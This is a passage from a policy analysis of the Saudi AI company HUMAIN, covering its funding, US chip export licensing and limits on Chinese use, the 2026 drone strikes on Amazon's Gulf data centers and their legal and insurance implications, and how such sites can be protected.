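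That leaves Aramco's cash, new money from PIF, HUMAIN's SpaceX shares and outside investors. Using Aramco's cash would take equity away from construction, and PIF wants to pay less. The SpaceX shares are perhaps the most natural source, since HUMAIN would be reinvesting the proceeds of an earlier startup investment. They were worth about $4.0 billion in mid-November, so selling them all would still leave HUMAIN $6 billion short of the original target.

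Outside investors could fill the gap. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside capital, possibly American, would also help HUMAIN keep its access to American chips. But those investors might prefer to invest in the data centers themselves, since the owners receive the rent.

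## The chip agreement with Washington and its limits on Chinese labs

The American companies that design the chips for HUMAIN's data centers need US permission to ship them to Saudi Arabia. Amin told Martin that he saw no "obstacles or issues" in getting the capacity HUMAIN needs. The only permission Washington has announced covers up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent. At HUMAIN's own ratio of GPUs to power, that is about 109 MW, less than 4% of the 3 GW target.

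### Why HUMAIN needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods. Its rules cover advanced AI chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, because the factory relies on American technology. BIS can refuse a license, limit the quantity or attach conditions.

Whether the most advanced AI chips need an export license depends mainly on their destination. BIS requires a license for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless a country also belongs to a group of closer partners such as A:5, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, a group that BIS uses to control missile technology.

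In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a long period of uncertainty afterwards about which parts still applied.

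### From supplier deals to an authorization

HUMAIN announced its main chip deals before it had public permission to import the chips. In May 2025, NVIDIA said HUMAIN planned up to 500 MW of data centers over five years, with several hundred thousand GPUs. Fortune (2025) also lists a $10 billion deal with AMD and partnerships with Qualcomm (200 MW) and the chip startup Groq.

President Trump and the crown prince met in Washington on 18 November 2025, and their governments signed a memorandum on AI. It gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). A day later the two foreign ministers welcomed a Strategic AI Partnership that includes "the supply of advanced semiconductors", Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*. The memorandum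 and the partnership are probably the same agreement. Neither government has published the text. When asked, the White House had no further details to offer, Kelley reported in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*.

On 19 November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized HUMAIN and the Emirati AI company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with them. Hawkins's sources for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* would not describe the security conditions. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) calls the decision a major reversal because Washington had been reluctant to let state-backed AI companies buy directly.

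| Date | Partner or authority | Quantity | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nvidia | 18,000 chips at first, up to 500 MW over five years | Plan |
| 2025 | AMD | 500 MW within five years | Plan |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the US over three years | Plan |
| November 2025 | Amazon's cloud business | Up to 150,000 chips from Nvidia and Amazon | Plan |
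| November 2025 | Commerce Department | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Permission |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | About 27,000 GPUs, up to 84 MW | Plan |

The two larger plans from November 2025 come from company releases, HUMAIN (2025) and Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* (2025). Some of the 600,000 GPUs are for sites in the United States, and those GPUs need no export license. The rows also overlap, so the total is unknown.

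HUMAIN's firmer projects, 84 MW of Nvidia systems and 100 MW promised to Luma, total 184 MW and already look too large for the 2025 authorization. Some of these chips may fall under another party's license, such as one held by the unnamed US customer or by the joint venture with AMD and Cisco. The limit is set in chip equivalents, so each newer and faster chip would probably use up more of it. EconoTimes reports that HUMAIN expects Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the generation after the GB300, in 2027.

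Some chips have arrived. HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud is running, and TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the AMD systems are serving customers in the kingdom and abroad. No second US authorization for HUMAIN was public by early December 2026, but one may have been granted, because the US government generally keeps individual licenses confidential.

### What Amin says about Chinese models

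Amin said the deal with Washington bars HUMAIN from training Chinese frontier models but lets it offer users Chinese open-weight models from its Saudi data centers. "HUMAIN is not furnishing a training cluster to Chinese frontier labs," he told Martin. "We are only providing inferencing."

It is unclear whether the agreement forbids anyone from training a Chinese model on HUMAIN's chips or only forbids renting training capacity to Chinese labs. A Saudi bank that wanted to train a Chinese open-weight model further on Arabic banking documents could do so only under the second reading. Amin's words fit that reading better, but HUMAIN's authorization could contain stricter terms.

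### How training and inference differ in practice

Inference takes roughly two calculations per model parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes about six because the system must also work out how to adjust each parameter. The bigger difference is that GPUs constantly exchange results during training and regularly save copies of the unfinished model, while small groups of GPUs can handle inference requests separately.

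The same GPUs can do both jobs. If each of the 35,000 authorized chips performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful calculations a second, a fairly cautious assumption, together they could do 10<sup>26</sup> in about 33 days, enough to train a very capable model. The chips, cables and cooling equipment would look the same to an outside observer whichever job the GPUs were doing.

Several common kinds of work also fall between the two:

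- Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It fits the definition of training in a policy statement from BIS (2025), which is feeding data into a model and using optimization to improve it. It may need only a few GPUs for a few hours.
- In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer updates the model. Producing the answers can take most of the compute, so much of the process looks like inference.
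- In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. A Chinese lab could do the inference in Riyadh and the training at home.

HUMAIN can't treat every training job as suspicious, because fine-tuning is one of its normal services. Ismail reports that the company sells its Nvidia cloud for model development and customization as well as inference.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

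Since Amin's interview, the US has tightened the rules on inference too. On 19 November 2026, a new rule took effect for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop these companies from using American chips for "training or running" advanced models. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to such a data center. A data center that takes on such customers after it has the chips also needs a license.

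Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. At Nvidia's published speeds, a GB300 scores about 60,000, so about 200 chips would reach the threshold. Even HUMAIN's 1.1 MW cloud, with roughly 350 GPUs, could exceed it if Chinese companies rented most of the machines. BIS also counts the chips in linked data centers together, so splitting a customer's work among them wouldn't avoid the rule.

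| Use of HUMAIN's chips | Amin's description | US rule since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab rents 1,000 GB300s to train a model | Not allowed | License needed |
| A Chinese lab rents 1,000 GB300s to run its model for its own users | Unclear | License needed |
| HUMAIN runs a downloaded Chinese model for Saudi users | Allowed | Probably no license |
| A Saudi bank fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model | Unclear | Probably no license |
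| A Chinese company's Saudi subsidiary rents 1,000 GB300s | Unclear | License needed |

The two "probably" entries depend on who receives the compute. The rule covers compute supplied "to or for" a company based in China, and a developer that has published its model isn't normally HUMAIN's customer. That could change if HUMAIN hosted the model on the developer's behalf or shared revenue with it. HUMAIN's plan to offer Chinese open-weight models therefore still seems allowed under the new rule, but "only providing inferencing" is no longer a sufficient defense.

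Any data center that was already supplying this much compute to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. HUMAIN is not known to have such customers. The government is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so the details may change.

### Checks that would help

Identifying customers is the most useful check, because the November rule depends on who they are. HUMAIN would need to trace each customer's owners up to the ultimate parent company, since a Chinese lab could rent through a firm in a third country. BIS already uses a similar check in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which requires applicants to list remote users based in China and seven other places (BIS, 2026).

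Usage records can help distinguish training from inference. A job that keeps 2,000 connected GPUs busy for three weeks is very likely training, while thousands of short requests whose volume rises and falls during the day look like inference. Recording the job type, chip count and network traffic would reveal most large training runs without exposing the customer's data. The records would be less reliable for detecting reinforcement learning and almost useless for detecting distillation, where the second stage, training one model on another's outputs, happens somewhere else.

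Inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the export records. This would reveal a missing server, but not a Chinese lab using a server over the internet. Records and inspections work best together, and ideally an outside auditor would be involved, because HUMAIN has an interest in keeping its customers.

The checks are harder in buildings that HUMAIN rents out. BIS has acknowledged in guidance on data centers that one company may own the site, another the computers, and others may provide security or use the machines. If a hyperscaler brings its own GPUs, HUMAIN may not know who the hyperscaler's customers are. HUMAIN has not published how it checks customers or whether US officials can inspect its sites.

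### How the United Arab Emirates got easier access

HUMAIN and the UAE's G42 had the same chip limit in November 2025, but the UAE has since gained a more favorable US export status. On 10 July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from export-control country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. It was the first Arab country to get that status, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

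BIS kept the license requirement for chips despite the UAE's new status and exempted only buyers on an approved list (Latham & Watkins, *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, 2026). G42 and its affiliate Core42 are on the list, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies by then or get a new approval.

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 status | None known by early December 2026 | Since July 2026 |
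| Main state-backed AI company | HUMAIN needs a license | G42 needs none until 6 April 2027 |
| Government agencies | Need a license | Need none |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and three other US companies | Need a license | Need none |
| Other companies | Apply for a license | Can apply for a place on the list, with a decision in 30 days |

The exemption for US companies may matter to HUMAIN as much as the one for G42. Amazon and xAI, two of HUMAIN's most important partners, can bring chips to Abu Dhabi without a license but need one for Riyadh. A hyperscaler choosing between two similar data centers could reasonably prefer the one with less paperwork. The license requirement therefore weakens HUMAIN's offer even if BIS approves every Saudi application.

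BIS's reasons for trusting the UAE included its export controls, its investment in the United States and its help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. BIS said the UAE "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during the strikes (quoted in Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi Arabia can point to a new defense agreement with Washington and a promise to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States. It could receive a similar upgrade, but there was no public sign of one by early December.

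Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies. HUMAIN would have difficulty doing the same. PIF and Aramco own all of it, and the crown prince chairs it. Its owners might welcome American minority investors, but selling control would defeat much of the purpose of a national AI company.

### Does HUMAIN really face "no obstacles"?

Amin has good reasons for confidence. Washington approved the chips about six months after HUMAIN's launch and promised to keep supporting exports to Saudi Arabia. The November 2026 rule added license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Brazil, but no comparable burden for Saudi Arabia, which already needed licenses.

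Amin's claim is still much broader than the public evidence. At HUMAIN's ratio, 3 GW would hold about 960,000 GPUs, more than 27 times the number authorized. Hyperscalers would bring many of these GPUs, but hyperscalers need licenses too. Amin may know of promises in the unpublished agreement that make later approvals nearly automatic. Outsiders can't check this, and a promise from one administration would not necessarily bind the next.

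Permission to buy chips also doesn't guarantee supply. Hancock (2026) warned in November, in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, that trouble at Nvidia could complicate the region's plans. HUMAIN's deals with AMD, Qualcomm and Groq give it some protection, but all four suppliers are American, so a change in US policy could affect them together. The claim is believable for the systems due in 2026 and 2027 but unproven for the gigawatts of capacity planned after that.

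### Should the US supply the Gulf?

The Commerce Department argues that selling to the Gulf promotes American AI dominance. If Saudi companies build on American chips and software, they will probably buy upgrades from the same suppliers, and Washington can attach conditions to each sale. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy" and describes the approvals as a precedent for later deals. Refusing to sell might push Saudi Arabia towards Chinese suppliers, though that risk depends on which chips China could deliver.

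Critics worry first about diversion, the transfer of chips to a forbidden buyer. In May 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected that it was unclear how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from China. Fortune notes that Saudi Arabia has defense technology agreements with China and that Aramco has spoken openly about using models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Aramco now owns 49% of HUMAIN. But using a downloaded Chinese model does not give a Chinese lab American chips.

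David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, responded to such worries in 2025 by pointing out that AI servers are enormous and that inspectors can count them. Counting is a good way to detect smuggling, but it can't detect remote use, which leaves every server in place. The administration conceded that counting isn't enough when it wrote the November 2026 rule.

The other objection is that the United States can't fully control a data center in another country. Once the chips are installed, Saudi Arabia could ignore the conditions or use the machines in ways the US dislikes. The US could respond by withholding repairs, software and new chips. That is a serious threat to a company that must replace its GPUs every five years or so, but it would take effect slowly, and a few months of training might be enough to cause the harm.

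American policy towards China is not consistent either. A day after the remote access rule took effect, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reported that Washington had approved direct sales to China. The two policies can coexist because Washington can screen those buyers individually. Still, strict limits on Chinese customers in Riyadh are harder to defend if some of them can buy American chips at home.

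The case for supplying chips to HUMAIN seems stronger while the quantities are small and the US approves them in stages. It would be stronger still if the two governments published the security conditions, since the public currently has to trust both of them.

### Whether the fund's investments need US approval

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. A chip license from BIS does not exempt HUMAIN's investments in American startups from this review.

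CFIUS can review any purchase that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. It can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data if the investor gets a board seat, private technical information or a say in important decisions. Filing is mandatory in some cases, including when a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor and the investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in one of these companies. HUMAIN meets the first condition. Its stakes in xAI and Luma appear to be below 25%, and it is not publicly known whether HUMAIN notified CFIUS about either.

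Filing can also be mandatory for a smaller stake if the startup's technology would need an export license for the investor's country. Latham & Watkins explains that A:5 status eases this requirement for some Emirati investments. HUMAIN can't use that relief, so the same investment could take longer for HUMAIN than for an Emirati fund, which might matter to a startup that needs money quickly.

HUMAIN's position that "We don't do passive investments" could invite more scrutiny from CFIUS, which is more lenient with passive investors. A contract to rent Saudi servers would not normally give HUMAIN control of a startup. But if HUMAIN also took a board seat, or could veto the startup's decision to move its computing elsewhere, CFIUS would have more reason to review the deal. Customer data could also raise concerns, especially if the startup moved Americans' health or financial records to Riyadh.

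## The March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On 1 and 2 March 2026, drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, both neighbors of Saudi Arabia. Amazon first expected to recover within hours, but six months later it told customers that it could not recover some of their data.

### The war up to December 2026

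The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American forces, including the UAE, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. It also blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz. Those three states later attacked Iran.

A ceasefire began on 8 April. Ten weeks later, on 17 June, Washington and Tehran signed an agreement that was meant to stop the fighting for good. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships. On 8 November President Trump told CNN that new American strikes were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in negotiations (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). A month later the talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that the two sides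 were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and that the US was blockading Iran's ports.

By then Saudi Arabia also faced attacks from Yemen. The Houthis, an Iran-backed group that controls the Yemeni capital, resumed their war with the Saudi-backed government over the summer. In October they launched a wave of drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

### Three damaged sites in two days

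The first strike came at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, late afternoon in the UAE. Amazon said that "objects" had hit a data center, "creating sparks and fire", the technology news site 404 Media reported. Firefighters cut the power to the building and to its generators, which would normally keep a data center running through a power cut.

Amazon redirected most traffic to its other UAE sites and advised customers to use them too, according to notices collected by the outage tracker IsDown (2026). But drones also struck a second UAE site. Amazon confirmed both direct hits in a notice late on 2 March, Pacific time. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) describes the notice as Amazon's first mention of drones.

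The Bahrain site began to fail at 05:56 UTC on 2 March. Amazon first called this a "localized power issue", according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which preserves the times of Amazon's notices. About 18 hours later, Amazon said that a drone had struck close to the building. It listed structural damage and loss of power across the three sites, and water damage from firefighting in some cases.

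Amazon's notices mention drones and "the conflict in the Middle East" but do not name Iran. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the US military. The claim is believable because direct hits on two buildings of the same company are unlikely to be accidents. It is less certain for Bahrain, where the drone may have had another target. The Guards also had a reason to claim that an accidental hit was deliberate.

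### What stopped working

The outage affected services that other software depends on, including rented servers (which Amazon calls EC2), file storage (S3) and databases. When storage fails, programs that keep their files there fail too, even if their own machines are undamaged. Amazon therefore focused first on restoring storage and one of its databases.

The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on the damaged services. People in the region had trouble with banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI.

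Kong, which makes software for managing connections between programs, was one of two software companies renting Amazon's machines that published their own accounts. On 2 March it tried to move its Bahrain service to Amazon's other sites there, but *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that critical AWS services in Bahrain were not responding. Kong then set up a temporary copy that let customers download their settings but not change them.

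At one point, the systems that the database company MongoDB ran in Bahrain for its customers were down, and it could neither move them nor restore them from backup, according to its *Impaired Cluster Operations*. It had no way to recover data that existed only in Bahrain. In the UAE, where some machines still worked, it urged customers to move their systems out immediately.

### How hours became months

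| Date in 2026 | Place | Amazon's estimate or finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE | Recovery "multiple hours away" |
| 2 March, 09:03 UTC | Bahrain | "Many hours" |
| 2 March, 14:23 UTC | Bahrain | At least a day |
| 3 March, 00:22 UTC | Both | "Prolonged" |
| Later, undated | Both | Several months |
| 15 September | Both | Some data beyond recovery |

The change came partly because Amazon could not inspect everything at once. It had to repair the buildings, cooling and power systems, coordinate with local authorities and make sure its staff could work safely. The damage also spread. On 24 March, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) repeated a Reuters report of a second disruption in Bahrain that month, linked to drone activity. In April, Amazon lost a second Bahrain site, and its entire service there went offline.

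It is unclear whether the March and April disruptions had the same cause. Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, but Amazon's later notices show that it was not.

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only at the UAE site that caught fire on 1 March, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Amazon was still trying to recover data from its other UAE sites and replacing damaged equipment. It promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, so repairs there will probably take more than a year.

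### Availability zones and why they failed together

Cloud companies plan for individual data centers to fail. Amazon divides its cloud into regions, such as Bahrain or the UAE, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with separate power and cooling. The zones in a region act as backups for one another (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). A bank can keep copies of its accounts in two zones, so that if one loses power, the other takes over.

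This works well when failures are independent, that is, when trouble in one zone doesn't make trouble in another more likely. A burst pipe in one building doesn't affect another 30 km away. Amazon keeps the zones in a region within about 100 km of each other because data must travel between them almost instantly. At that spacing, most fires and floods would hit only one zone, but drones that can fly many hundreds of kilometers could reach several.

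In an example with invented numbers, a region has three sites, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million. If there is also a 0.5% chance of an attack that disables all three, the chance of losing them all rises to about one in 200. That is 5,000 times higher, even though an attack is half as likely as an ordinary failure at any one site.

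| Outcome in one year | Ordinary failures only | With a 0.5% chance of an attack on all three |
|---|---|---|
| At least two sites fail | 1 in 3,356 | 1 in 189 |
| All three fail | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 |
| All three fail, and so does a copy abroad | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The last row assumes that the copy abroad has its own 1% chance of failing and that the attack can't reach it. A fourth or fifth site in the same region would hardly help, because the same attack could disable those too, and making each building more reliable would not help much either. Only putting a copy farther away or making a joint attack less likely would change the result much.

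In early March 2026, drone strikes badly damaged two of Amazon's three availability zones (AZs) in the UAE. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. By September, Amazon listed all three as affected. Amazon said in a notice stored by Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

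Zones can also share software. On 2 March only one Bahrain zone had lost power, but Amazon spent part of the day restoring the system that customers use to start machines in the other zones. This is probably why Kong could not move its service. In a crisis, customers all try to start replacement machines at once, which may cause that system to fail.

Customers could avoid permanent loss by keeping a copy of their data in another country, and Amazon says most had moved before the Bahrain region went offline. Some organizations may not have been legally allowed to store data abroad, because governments often require banks and public bodies to keep sensitive data within the country. These rules, which Saudi Arabia also has, prevent organizations from using the best protection against an attack on several sites at once.

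AI training is even harder to protect with spare sites than inference. A company can copy a half-trained model abroad in a few hours, but few companies keep enough connected GPUs idle to continue training it there.

### Threats since the spring

Amazon's notices describe no new losses after the April failure in Bahrain. DeepLearning.AI reported that Iran also threatened other data centers in the region. Iranian attacks on Saudi Arabia in the spring included strikes on oil refineries and missiles aimed at an air base and Riyadh's airport.

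The more recent threats to Saudi business come from the Houthis. On 9 November they told foreign companies in the kingdom to register their locations with a Houthi office in Sanaa if they wanted to avoid attack, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. The offer was open to companies from countries that take no part in what the Houthis call aggression against Yemen, so an American cloud company probably would not qualify.

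Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthis issue multiple threats targeting Saudi facilities, airspace* (2026) reports that on 20 November the Houthis threatened a power plant in southwestern Saudi Arabia and a financial center in Riyadh. They also said they would attack every Saudi port on the Red Sea if the Saudi-led coalition bombed the Yemeni port of Hodeidah. HUMAIN is building one of its campuses at Oxagon, which has a port on that coast. An attack on a power plant can also disrupt a data center by cutting off its electricity.

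The Houthis have carried out some of their threats. *Riyadh's iconic Faisaliah Tower struck by drone in Houthi attack* (Azhari, 2026) reports that a drone hit the Faisaliah Tower on 6 December, the fifth Riyadh office tower the Houthis had struck in less than a month. The strike caused limited damage and no injuries. Saudi forces shot down several other drones that day.

News reports from September to early December do not appear to include any strike on a Saudi data center. This is only mildly reassuring, because the kingdom had few large data centers to hit, and HUMAIN's biggest campus is in the same city as the towers. In Bahrain, a drone cut a data center's power by landing near it.

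### When a data center is a lawful target

Most lawyers start from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which allows attacks only on military objectives. A building counts as a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but lawyers widely treat its basic rules as binding on every country.

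A building that serves both civilians and soldiers can pass these tests. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of legal experts, treats computer infrastructure as a military objective if armed forces use it, even when civilians use it too. The US military's legal manual goes further and also allows attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many lawyers reject this as too broad, because almost any large business could then become a target.

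Iran could reasonably argue that it attacked military objectives if American forces were using the damaged data centers in March. DeepLearning.AI reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude model on AWS. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made Gulf data centers "dual use" for its own armed forces.

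The Guards' stated reason for the strikes was about Amazon as a company, which is a weak point because the law applies to each building separately. A contract that Amazon carries out in Oregon would not make its building in Abu Dhabi a lawful target. Amazon has dozens of data center regions, including two in the United States reserved for government work. It is not publicly known whether the military used the sites in Bahrain or the UAE, and the US government has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

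Iran would also have difficulty meeting the second test. Armed forces can usually move their work to another region, so destroying one data center may delay them only briefly. A local bank that has to keep its data in the country may not be able to do the same. An attack can therefore do a great deal of civilian damage but little military damage.

Even when the target is lawful, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to limit that harm. Injuries and damaged buildings clearly count as harm, but lawyers disagree about lost data. Most of the 2017 *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that data is not an "object" under the law, while the Red Cross argues that this leaves civilians with too little protection. The permanent data losses in Bahrain and the UAE make the disagreement much more practical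 than it was then.

A separate dispute is whether Iran had any right to attack the Gulf states. Iran said that a country whose territory others use for attacks on Iran is a legitimate target. The Gulf governments replied that they had not been involved in the war, and the UN Security Council condemned the strikes. But whether a target is lawful does not depend on whether the attacker had the right to use force. On the public evidence, Iran has not shown that the Amazon buildings were military objectives. That could change if the US disclosed what its forces were running there.

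### Customers, construction and insurance

The effects on Amazon's customers are the best documented. Amazon said most had resumed work in other regions but gave no number. It also suspended some billing for Bahrain and the UAE, so it has been losing income there while paying for repairs. Amazon can afford this. Haranas reports that its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion this year, mostly on new infrastructure. HUMAIN has no similar protection against such losses because most of its planned capacity is in one country.

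The evidence on new construction is mixed. OpenAI had planned to take 1 GW of a 5 GW complex in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by September, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), MSN's reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. The article connects the stalled deal with the strikes, but a lease of that size could be delayed for many other reasons. OpenAI did not comment.

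Amazon still plans to expand in the Gulf. At the end of August it said its first Saudi cloud region was on track to open in December 2026 and it would offer up to 50 MW with HUMAIN by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Amazon had probably spent much of the money for the region before the war, so the 50 MW plan is better evidence of its confidence, though it is a small commitment for a company of Amazon's size.

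Other effects are still predictions or proposals. Markovic thinks Amazon's sites in the region will probably be attacked again. The UAE is considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That would make them more expensive to build. Justin Copie, whose company is an Amazon partner, told Haranas that computing capacity is scarcer than people realize. If he is right, some customers will accept the risk of using Gulf data centers because they can't find enough capacity elsewhere.

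The effect on insurance depends mostly on how likely insurers think another attack is. By the rough costs used earlier, a megawatt of AI computing needs a building worth $12 million and chips worth $12.8 million. If an attack had a 1% chance of destroying both in a given year, an insurer would have to charge about $250,000 a year to break even. That is about 6% of the $4.1 million yearly cost of power, building and chips. At a 5% chance, the premium would rise to $1.24 million, enough to cancel the 30% discount that Amin says Saudi Arabia offers.

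Both percentages are invented, and most attacks would destroy only part of a site, so the real cost could be much lower. But insurers normally charge more than the expected loss, especially when one attack could damage several of the buildings they cover.

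## How HUMAIN says it is protecting its data centers

When Amin told Martin that HUMAIN was "hardening" its data centers, he said little about what that involved. His public description consists of four claims:

- HUMAIN's data centers are "distributed across the country".
- They are "being very well hardened in terms of security architecture".
- Data centers now count as "critical national infrastructure".
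- Saudi Arabia is applying what Aramco learned from securing its oil facilities.

Amin gave no design, budget or schedule, and HUMAIN had apparently published none by 6 December. "Security architecture" could mean concrete walls, but it is also a common term for protection against hackers. It is unclear whether the Saudi government has given the sites any formal status. If it has, the main benefit would probably be priority for air defense, fuel and repair crews.

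Outsiders can partly check the claim about distribution. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) places the company's first two sites in Riyadh and Dammam, about 400 km apart, and the Oxagon campus is on the opposite coast from Dammam. The sites are therefore spread out, but about four-fifths of the capacity with a known location would be on one campus, at Al Sa'ad in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) describes six plots of 1 GW each there. Oxagon would have 1.5 GW and Dammam up to 100 MW.

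The war has not made HUMAIN give up that campus. Three weeks after Amin's interview, MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported that the company had chosen a builder for it. HUMAIN could still move the later plots elsewhere, since it doesn't expect to reach 6 GW until 2034.

The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, seems to be moving away from a single large campus. It had planned a 5 GW campus of 26 square kilometers, almost the same area as Al Sa'ad. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, the project will now probably become a network of sites across the country, though the first gigawatt should go ahead as planned with some added protection. G42, which leads the project, replied that work was progressing as planned.

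### What each kind of protection can do

The Emirati plans are more specific than anything HUMAIN has said. Reuters lists underground construction, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already built data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves.

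| Method | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Keeps one attack from stopping all the work | Every site needs its own power, staff and defense |
| Stronger or underground buildings | Reduce damage from blast and debris | Can't withstand every direct hit |
| Spare power and cooling | Keep undamaged machines running | Don't help if the machines themselves burn |
| Copies of data elsewhere | Prevent permanent loss | Don't provide machines to run the work |
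| Stocks of spare parts | Shorten repairs | Expensive for chips, which lose value in storage |
| State air defense | Stops many drones and missiles before they arrive | Some get through, and debris falls on the area below |

Neither HUMAIN nor the UAE has published the cost of this protection, but the value of the buildings and chips is easier to estimate. MEED's figure for the 100 MW building at Al Sa'ad is $10 million per megawatt. The chip loan that Nexithon Technologies describes adds $11.7 million per megawatt, for a total of $21.7 million per megawatt. If thicker walls and roofs added 10% to the cost of construction, an invented figure, they would cost $1 million per megawatt, or under 5% of the value of the building and chips. Over a 15-year life, ignoring interest, they would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of total loss by about 0.3 percentage points. Building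 underground could cost much more.

Whether it makes sense to stockpile a spare part depends on how quickly the part ages. A spare transformer can stay useful for years in a warehouse, and it could save HUMAIN a two-to-four-year wait for a new one. Enough spare GPUs for 5 MW would cost about $59 million, earn no rent in storage and be out of date within about five years. It would usually be better to install them at another site and rent them out on terms that let HUMAIN take them back in an emergency.

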